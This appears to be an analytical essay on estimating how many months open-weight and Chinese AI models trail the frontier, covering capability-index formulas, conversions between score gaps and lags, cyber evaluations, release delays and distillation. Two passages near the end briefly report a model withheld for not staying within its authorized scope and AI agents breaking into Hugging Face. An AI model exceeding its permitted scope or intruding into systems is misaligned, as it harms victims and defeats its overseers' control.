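The Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded that paper and some of its researchers helped write it, though the index itself belongs to Epoch AI. It combines 41 benchmarks and works with each model's total score on a benchmark instead of its results on single tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects from model m on benchmark b:

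expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(b) · [C(m) − D(b)]))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope, so α accounts for how this variation shrinks the gaps between models on real benchmarks.

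Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). The last row of the table applies the formula to an 8-point gap, the average distance between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
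| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Score of a model 8 points ahead of one that scores 50% | 65% | 84% |

The same gap in ECI points therefore changes the odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks. An 8-point gap nearly doubles the odds on WeirdML and multiplies them by more than five on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI fits capabilities, difficulties and slopes with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each. It publishes the average and a 90% interval. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as reference points. Neither has an error bar, because the other models' intervals are relative to these two.

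Checking whether two of these intervals overlap is a poor test of a gap. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and Kimi K3 scores 157.3 (154.7 to 159.7). The intervals overlap slightly, yet the gap of 5.2 points is about twice its standard error if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, since both scores depend on the same estimates of benchmark difficulty. Epoch AI could test the gap directly by calculating it for each set of plausible values and publishing an interval for it.

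### Testing the assumptions

Both indexes rely on the assumption that one number can summarize a model's ability, and the evidence for it is fairly good. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories, so a model that does well at one kind of work usually does well at others.

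The agreement is not complete, though. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large common factor and a second, of borderline significance, that distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Kimi K3 is also uneven, with strong results in coding and weak early results on FrontierMath. A single score places such a model somewhere in the middle, too low for its strong areas and too high for its weak ones.

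One remedy is to score each domain separately. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark and re-estimates the models' capabilities from one domain's results. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so a gap on it is very weak evidence of a gap in cyber ability. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to produce a cyber version.

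IRT can handle missing results if they are unrelated to how well the models would have done, but developers choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this problem and says that Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce it, because they report results whatever the outcome. Elsewhere, Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the measured gap with closed models would be too small.

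CAISI also ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and used IRT to estimate its score on the full set, 32%. This method is reasonable if the missing tasks resemble the others, but it can't show whether a model is unusually good or bad at the tasks it never attempted.

Early estimates for Kimi K3 varied with the data available. The day after its announcement, scaling01 predicted an ECI of 158.3 from its Artificial Analysis score, then calculated 155.5 from the first benchmark results. Epoch AI's later figure, 157.3, was within the error margins of both. But the two early estimates differ by 2.8 points, more than half of Kimi K3's eventual gap with Claude Fable 5.

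Epoch AI fits all results together, so each new batch also changes the scores of old models. The table compares Epoch AI's scores from late May 2026 with those in a later edition that includes models released in August.

| Model | Score in May | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 161.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | 156.5 |
| Muse Spark | 155.1 | 152.6 |
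| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 151.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro went from just ahead of GPT-5.4 to almost two points behind. The gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 grew from 7.8 points to 10.7, although neither model had changed. New test results may explain part of this. Epoch AI also replaced an older fitting method with the Bayesian one, apparently between the two editions, since GPT-5 has an error bar only in the earlier table. Both scores in a gap should therefore come from the same edition, and a claim that the gap has widened should compare the old and new models under the same fit.

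Different suites can also produce different gaps even when both are scored with IRT. CAISI and Epoch AI both place V4 Pro about level with GPT-5.4 mini, but Claude Opus 4.6 is 43% of the way from V4 Pro to GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 61% of the way on Epoch AI's. CAISI's own suite also changes, and its July report on GLM-5.2 has no ARC-AGI-2 results.

### What a 2.7% lead means

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. The article does not say what the 2.7% is a percentage of, but it reports that the two countries' models had traded places at the top of rankings, which suggests a rating based on public votes, like Arena's.

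Percentage differences between such ratings mean little because the zero point is arbitrary. Suppose the American model is rated 1,500 and the Chinese model 1,460, a lead of 40 points, or 2.7%. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave all the predicted votes unchanged but shrink the lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.7%. CAISI's and Epoch AI's scales also have arbitrary zero points. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 58% on CAISI's scale and by 6% on Epoch AI's.

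The difference in points, by contrast, has a definite meaning. On a scale where 400 points are a tenfold difference in odds, a 40-point lead gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) = 55.7%

so voters who preferred one of the two answers would choose the American model about 56 times in 100. That is a narrow lead, but it measures which answers people like, and a model could have the same lead with voters while being far ahead or behind on difficult technical work. If Stanford's figure instead refers to a score out of 100, the conversion does not apply, and a 2.7% lead would mean something like 80.0% against 77.9% correct.

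China Daily's article also gives a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 15% earlier in 2026 to 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. These percentages can show a trend if Bloomberg Intelligence calculated them all the same way. They can't be combined with Stanford's 2.7%, because the gap would then appear to have nearly closed in March and more than tripled by May.

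## Converting a score gap into months

An evaluator converts a score gap into months by comparing the follower's score with the scores and release dates of earlier frontier models. Reasonable methods can give very different answers. For Kimi K3 in July 2026, the estimates ranged from just over one month to eleven.

### Looking backward and forward

If the follower came out on date t with a score of s, and T(s) is the date on which the frontier first reached s, then

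backward-looking lag = t − T(s)

The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the frontier's present level. It is a forecast, so it depends on guesses about the follower's future computing power, staff and methods. The backward-looking lag depends only on models that already exist, and it is usually the one writers mean when they don't specify.

A score gap can be converted into either the time since the frontier was at the follower's level or the time the follower will need to reach the frontier's current level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the follower is 7 points behind. If the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, it was at the follower's level 6 months ago. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need 8.4 months to reach the frontier's current level.

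### Neighbouring models, interpolation and trend lines

Developers release frontier models every few weeks or months, so the frontier rises in steps, and a follower's score usually falls between those of two successive frontier models. An evaluator can bound the lag using the last frontier model that scored below the follower and the first that scored above it. Counting from the release of the higher-scoring model gives the shortest lag, and counting from the release of the lower-scoring one gives the longest. This range doesn't depend on assumptions about what happened between the two releases, but it is wide if they are far apart.

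Interpolation assumes that the frontier climbed steadily between the two releases and finds the date on which it would have passed the follower's score:

T(s) = T(low) + [T(high) − T(low)] · [s − S(low)] / [S(high) − S(low)]

Here S(low) and S(high) are the neighbours' scores, and T(low) and T(high) are their release dates. Nobody released a model on the date in between, so the result is at best a guess about progress inside the leading companies.

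Fitting trend lines means drawing one smooth curve through the leader's record scores and another through the follower's, then measuring the horizontal distance between them. Each curve draws on many scores, so a single lucky one matters less. However, the result depends on the shape chosen for the curves, and the method is slow to show a real change of pace. It also measures how far behind the follower usually is, and the follower's newest model may be closer or further behind than that.

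All three methods use release dates, and a model can have more than one. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but, as AISI noted, planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. Using the weights' publication date instead of the announcement date would make every backward-looking lag for Kimi K3 about half a month longer.

### Kimi K3 by each method

scaling01 applied all of these methods to Kimi K3 a day after its announcement. The author is a pseudonymous blogger, so the results below serve mainly to illustrate the methods. All figures are in months.

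| Method | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest frontier model above | 1.2 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.4 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| Interpolation | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Nearest frontier model below | 1.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 5.3 (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| Trend lines | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, to Claude Mythos Preview | not calculated | 11.0 |

Among the neighbouring models, Claude Fable 5 came out 37 days (1.2 months) before Kimi K3, and Claude Opus 4.8 came out 49 days (1.6 months) before it. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index and came out only 7 days before it, but it doesn't affect the lag because Fable 5 had passed Kimi K3's level a month earlier. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 Pro came out 133 days before Kimi K3, and GPT-5.3 Codex came out 161 days before it.

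The ECI result changes with Epoch AI's scores from May. The preliminary score of 155.5 that scaling01 used for Kimi K3 placed it just above GPT-5.3 Codex. In the May table, GPT-5.3 Codex scores 155.9, just above Kimi K3, so the model below Kimi K3 is GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 and came out on 11 December 2025. The lag becomes 5.3 to 7.1 months, or 5.7 by interpolation. Combining scores from two fits of the index is not strictly valid, but it shows that a change of 0.4 points can move the range by a month or more when the follower is close to a step.

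Epoch AI's later score for Kimi K3, 157.3, supports the shorter estimate. GPT-5.4 scored 156.5 in the same edition. If GPT-5.4 Pro kept the 1.6-point lead it had over GPT-5.4 in May, it was the first frontier model to score above Kimi K3, and the lag was at least 4.4 months.

A range of 4.4 to 5.3 months also understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only the time between two releases. The preliminary score has a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. According to the May scores, the frontier passed the lower end with GPT-5.2 Pro in December and the upper end with GPT-5.5 in April. Counting from the releases of these two models gives a lag of 2.8 to 7.1 months.

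The trend lines give longer lags than the neighbouring models do on both indexes, probably because Kimi K3 was better than expected from earlier Chinese models. scaling01 says that only future releases can show whether it was an outlier or the start of a faster trend. The ECI figure can be roughly checked against the frontier's pace, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. A line with that slope through GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, reaches Kimi K3's score at the end of December 2025. This gives a lag of 6.5 months at Kimi K3's release, close to the 6.1 in the table.

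To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. The Chinese trend line reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after that launch. When Kimi K3 was announced, the projected remaining wait was only 7.7 months.

A simpler calculation gives a shorter lag. Kimi K3 needed 5.5 more points to match Mythos Preview, and Moonshot AI's models were gaining 13.8 points a year on scaling01's fit, so Moonshot AI would close the gap in 4.8 months, 8 months after Mythos Preview's launch. The largest uncertainty is in Mythos Preview's score, which scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own version of the index, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. At Moonshot AI's pace, the ends of that interval give forward-looking lags of 5.4 and 12.4 months.

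Extending the trend lines further is even riskier. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's lines showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI the lines never crossed. Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of its tests, and the American lead on its index has grown, so little evidence now supports the 2027 date.

### How eight points can equal four months

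Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months in early 2026. That seems to conflict with their average gap of 8 points, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart but came out 8.5 months apart. Both figures can be right because the frontier advances in steps, and they are measured from different points on those steps.

On 28 May 2026, the last day of the analysis, Kimi K2.6 was the leading open-weight model with a score of 151.6, which was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5, which had come out 9.7 months earlier. But the frontier stayed close to GPT-5's level for more than three months, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) on 18 November 2025. Epoch AI counts from the most recent date on which the frontier was no better than the open model, which was the end of that period, so Kimi K2.6 was 6.3 months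 behind.

Counting ties as catching up shortens the lag further. Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples of the benchmark results and refits the index to each one. If the open-weight model beats an older frontier model in at least 5% of the refits, it counts as having caught up with that model. For example, if Kimi K2.6 passes this test against GPT-5.2 Pro (2.6 points ahead) but fails it against GPT-5.3 Codex (4.3 points ahead), the lag starts on 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex came out, and is 3.7 months.

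The same model on the same day was therefore 9.7 months behind counting from GPT-5's release, 6.3 months behind by its own score, and 3.7 months behind if ties count. Epoch AI's averages over the whole period are six months without ties and four months with them. Dividing the 8-point gap by the frontier's pace of 14 points a year gives 6.9 months, which is closer to the six-month average.

Counting ties is reasonable for finding when the evidence stops showing a difference, but it gives poorly measured models a shorter lag. In an earlier Epoch AI table, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and the July 2025 version of its Qwen3-235B both scored 145.3. The upper end of the 90% interval was 153.2 for Qwen3-Max and 148.4 for Qwen3-235B. Since the index fixes GPT-5 at 150, only Qwen3-Max would count as having caught up with GPT-5.

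Epoch AI used a different rule for its comparison of China and the United States, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. It found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, then 14 months old.

A fixed tolerance treats well-measured and badly measured models alike, and it can change the gap in months a great deal near a step. On 19 April 2026, the highest-scoring Chinese model in the May table was GLM-5.1, at 149.94, which was 0.06 points below GPT-5. With a one-point tolerance, the two models count as level and the gap is 5.0 months. Without the tolerance, the gap is 8.4 months.

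The seven-month average gap for China and the four-month average gap for open-weight models can't show that open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Chinese ones. The two analyses cover different periods and count ties differently, and nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

Editions of the same analysis are also hard to compare. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 table, o3 and GPT-5 are 2.7 points apart. Epoch AI evidently revised the scores in between, so the change from 7 points to 8 is weak evidence that the gap grew.

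### Why the gap can grow while the lag stays the same

If the frontier rises at a steady pace, the gap in points is the pace multiplied by the lag:

gap = pace × lag

When the frontier advances faster, the same lag in months is a larger gap in points. Epoch AI found that the frontier's pace on the ECI rose by 90% in April 2024. A six-month lag is a gap of 7 points at today's pace of 14 points a year, but would have been about 3.7 points at the earlier pace of roughly 7.4 points a year.

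Because the lag is the score gap divided by the frontier's pace, it can shrink even when the gap stays the same. If a follower stays 7 points behind while the frontier's pace rises from 7.4 to 14 points a year, its lag falls from about 11 months to 6. A shrinking lag may therefore reflect a faster frontier, and readers need the score gap to tell whether the follower is catching up.

On a scale where scores double at regular intervals, the score gap between two models widens even if the lag in months stays constant. According to scaling01, the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a follower that stays four months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader can. The gap is 30 minutes when the leader reaches one-hour tasks, and four hours a year later, when the leader reaches eight-hour tasks.

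On a single benchmark with a maximum score, the score gap between a leader and a follower widens and then narrows, even if the lag in months stays constant. For example, a follower might always trail by six months, or 7 ECI points, on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. When the leader scores 11%, the follower scores 3%. About a year later they score 67% and 32%, and after another year 97% and 89%. The gap goes from 8 percentage points to 35 and back to 8.

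A new frontier model also raises the gap at once without affecting the backward-looking lag. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, Kimi K2.6's gap on the May scores grew from 6.1 points to 7.8. The release didn't change its lag, because the date the frontier had passed its score was still 18 November. A backward-looking lag grows by one day each day and falls only when the follower releases something better, so it doesn't measure how far the leader has just jumped.

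### The lag in cyber ability

AISI measures the lag to estimate how long defenders may have before others can use today's best cyber abilities without safeguards. It found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. AISI has not published the scores from those earlier tests.

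The shorter end of the range comes from 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both about four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark interprets the same results as placing V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. That would put V4 Pro 5.0 to 8.5 months behind, with AISI's figure at the short end.

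The longer end comes from The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. V4 Pro's lag on this test is therefore at least about seven months and could be much longer, so it may exceed the headline range. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It adds that a model may stall on one because it lacks either cyber skill or the ability to plan over a long run.

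Every model had the same token limits, but the cost of a run varied. A full run of 100 million tokens on a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore be less far behind than the lag suggests, if the cheaper model can complete the attack at all. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

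AISI concludes that defenders have only a short window to prepare, which is a claim about the forward-looking lag, but its evidence is backward-looking. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched closed models from November 2025 to February 2026. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its results can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. If the jumps are harder to match, the window will be longer than four to seven months.

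### Estimates through November 2026

Several other analysts have published lags since the spring of 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives the shortest lag that neighbouring models allow. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind and V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind. The longest lag of any record-setting open model was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 from December 2024.

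The choice between public and private tests can change the estimated lag by months. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment made before the release of GLM-5.2. In that analysis, Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese developers train their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps unintentionally.

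Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models lagged by about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The July edition of its report gave the gap as 3% of performance and did not convert it into time. The September figure comes from a curve fitted to METR's time horizons, which are uncertain for any one model. For example, the standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol has an interval from 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range that equals a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

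The most recent measurement is of cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached on Epoch AI's cyber index six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding to 16 October 2026.

The table lists the main estimates in order of publication, with lags in months. The general estimates cover many kinds of task.

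| Source and date | Follower | Domain | How the source counts | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models since 2023 | General (ECI) | Statistical ties count as level | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | General (ECI) | Scores within 1 point count as level | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General (CAISI's tests) | American models of similar ability | About 8 |
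| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models since January 2026 | General (ECI) | Statistical ties count as level | 4 on average, 6 without ties |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General (Artificial Analysis index) | Earliest closed model at least as good | 3.4 |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times, June 2026 | Chinese models before GLM-5.2 | General | Public and private tests separately | 4 to 6 public, 8 to 10 private |
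| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General (CAISI's tests) | Similar to GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General (preliminary ECI) | Neighbouring models, trend lines | 4.4 to 5.3, 6.1 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Cyber | Closed models with similar results | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Software (METR's time horizons) | Fitted curve | 4.4 |
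| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber (Epoch AI's cyber index) | When the closed frontier had the same score | 6 to 7 |

The estimates for GLM-5.2 range from 3.4 to nearly 7 months because each source judged it to be level with a different older model. It was judged level with GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index, Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, GPT-5.2 in CAISI's tests and Opus 4.5 in the simulated attack. The estimates for V4 Pro differ even more, from 2.2 to about 8 months.

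Summaries of these figures often leave out the domain. In November, Tom's Hardware described Epoch AI's cyber finding as a six-to-seven-month "gap in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The finding covers only cyber ability, and a backward-looking lag measures how long ago the frontier was at GLM-5.3's level, not the distance to the newest closed model. According to the same article, Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter American controls on chips and on the copying of models. That is a forecast, which none of the measurements in the table has tested yet.

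## From models to organizations and countries

Lag estimates so far measure the time between one model's release and another's, so they compare what developers have published. Governments usually want to know what the developers can do. The two differ when a company uses a stronger model than any it sells, or when it built its own model partly by copying a rival's.

### Models held back

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and decided not to release it to the public, largely because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), only a small number of partners would get access, to use it for defensive security work.

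Anthropic later released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, available only to trusted partners. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports the newer Fable's scores with safeguards on unless otherwise noted, so the scores may understate the performance available to Anthropic's staff.

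OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra before its customers did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that by 7 August, OpenAI had run internal tests and could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced access for a limited set of organizations 27 days later. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

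In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that release delays make Chinese developers look closer to the frontier than they are. He thinks Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Chinese companies can use those months to raise their benchmark scores, and Lambert considers this the most likely main reason they stay near the frontier. He gives no dates for either side, and Z.ai may also be taking longer to release its models. It let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first and planned to publish the weights about two weeks after the announcement.

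If both developers had their models for some time before release, the lag between the developers is

developer lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

The table applies this to Kimi K3, which came out 37 days after the first public model to beat it on the Artificial Analysis index and 133 days after the first to beat it on the preliminary ECI. The delays in the table are assumptions, and the lags are in months.

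| Leader's delay | Follower's delay | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 42 days | 7 days | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 114 days | 7 days | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| 218 days | 7 days | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| 42 days | 90 days | −0.4 | 2.8 |

The 42-day delay runs from Mythos Preview's first internal use to its announcement. The two longer delays for the leader come from Cloutier and colleagues, who report that GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training. They also estimate that Fable 5 was released 114 days after Mythos finished training, if that training ended in mid-February. Both delays probably make the correction too large, because developers keep improving a model after its main training. Anthropic also calls the model behind Fable 5 new, so it may have finished training later than Mythos Preview.

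The last row shows that the correction can go the other way. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that Chinese companies held up releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Assuming a 90-day delay on Moonshot AI's side, Kimi K3 would have been slightly ahead on the Artificial Analysis index.

One of these corrections needs fewer assumptions. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview 142 days, or 4.7 months, before Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Based on its estimated ECI score, that version would probably have beaten Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. If so, Anthropic's lead was at least 4.7 months instead of 1.2, minus however long Moonshot AI had Kimi K3 in-house. On the ECI, counting from the same date increases the lag only from 4.4 months to 4.7, because OpenAI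 had released GPT-5.4 Pro in early March.

Release delays distort a trend only if they change over time. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model of the reasoning era and 4.8 months to match the first of the agentic era. Longer safety testing in the US could produce this drop, but their two examples suggest that the leaders' delays have shortened since GPT-4. If so, the developers' lag has fallen by more than the public lag. Two models are a small sample, however, and neither opened the reasoning or the agentic era.

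Release delays also hide part of the gap in scores. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 ECI points a year. At that pace, a developer that holds back its best model for 42 days is 1.6 points ahead of its public record, and one that holds it back for 114 days is 4.4 points ahead. The longer delay hides more than half as many points as the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, which was 8 points.

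### What an organization can do with its models

Two companies with the same model can have different abilities if one can run more copies of it, and the model's score doesn't reflect this difference. Suppose the model solves a certain problem in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and a success is easy to recognize, a company with enough chips for 20 attempts a day has an 18% chance of solving the problem that day, and a company with enough for 400 has a 98% chance, a gap of 80 percentage points.

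Chips also limit what a company can build next. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to Axios. Chinese companies have less hardware and fewer people. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, wrote in December 2026 that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. She estimates that salaries at Chinese labs are roughly an eighth of those at American labs, and says that a shortage of computing power leaves researchers at Chinese labs less free to try new ideas.

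However, a company's staff and chips are poor predictors of its next score. Lambert is puzzled that American companies have far more resources but can't pull away in capabilities. He thinks Z.ai probably gets more from its computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic, and that it aims at fewer uses. Its flagship models can't process images, for example, and he expects GLM-5.3 to be narrower than Fable or Sol. Coding scores alone wouldn't show whether a company does one kind of work well or serves many kinds of customers.

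The owner of a stronger model could gain a further advantage by using it privately for its own research. OpenAI said that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Anthropic found less benefit from Mythos Preview. Employees credited the model with major research contributions in the first weeks of internal use, but Anthropic concluded that these claims had not held up, according to passages quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. Anthropic attributes the advances behind the model to human researchers, but concedes that it can't publish the details that would prove this. It also judged that the model would not compress two years of progress into one, but was less confident in this judgment than it had been for any earlier model.

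An organization's capabilities also include what it can do with other companies' models. When agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face, an American company, used a Chinese model to work out what had happened, according to the host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. A firm with many chips can get more out of an open-weight model than its developer can.

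### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to give similar answers. Records of the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because they show how it reached its answers. Training on model outputs is ordinary. Anthropic, for example, used synthetic data from other models for Mythos Preview, without naming them. The dispute is about developers who collect a competitor's outputs without permission.

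Considerable evidence indicates that people linked to Chinese developers collected model outputs on a large scale, though most of it comes from American companies' private records. In February 2026 Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic says it traced one campaign to Moonshot AI because details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours.

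Later reports described more distillation. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* covers Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to a report carried by WDEZ. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation attacks in September and dated DeepSeek's activity back to at least late 2024.

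It is harder to show that the outputs went into a particular model. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Fable 5, which had come out only 37 days earlier, leaving time for some late-stage training at most. Researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's Greg Brockman would not confirm the accusation (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Ten weeks later OpenAI accused Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

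The most specific claim came in late October, when The Information reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's upgraded V4.1-Flash had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. The claim rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has published server logs or training data to support it, as International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out. Moonshot AI had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

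Nobody has shown how much of a model's ability came from distillation. Just Security concludes that engineering alone does not explain China's apparent gains in efficiency. Lambert thinks distillation is not the major factor, because a developer can't distil the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error, or the infrastructure to run them at scale. He adds that American data companies sell to Chinese labs, which may be buying many of the same environments as American developers. Such purchases make Chinese progress depend on American suppliers even when they break no rules.

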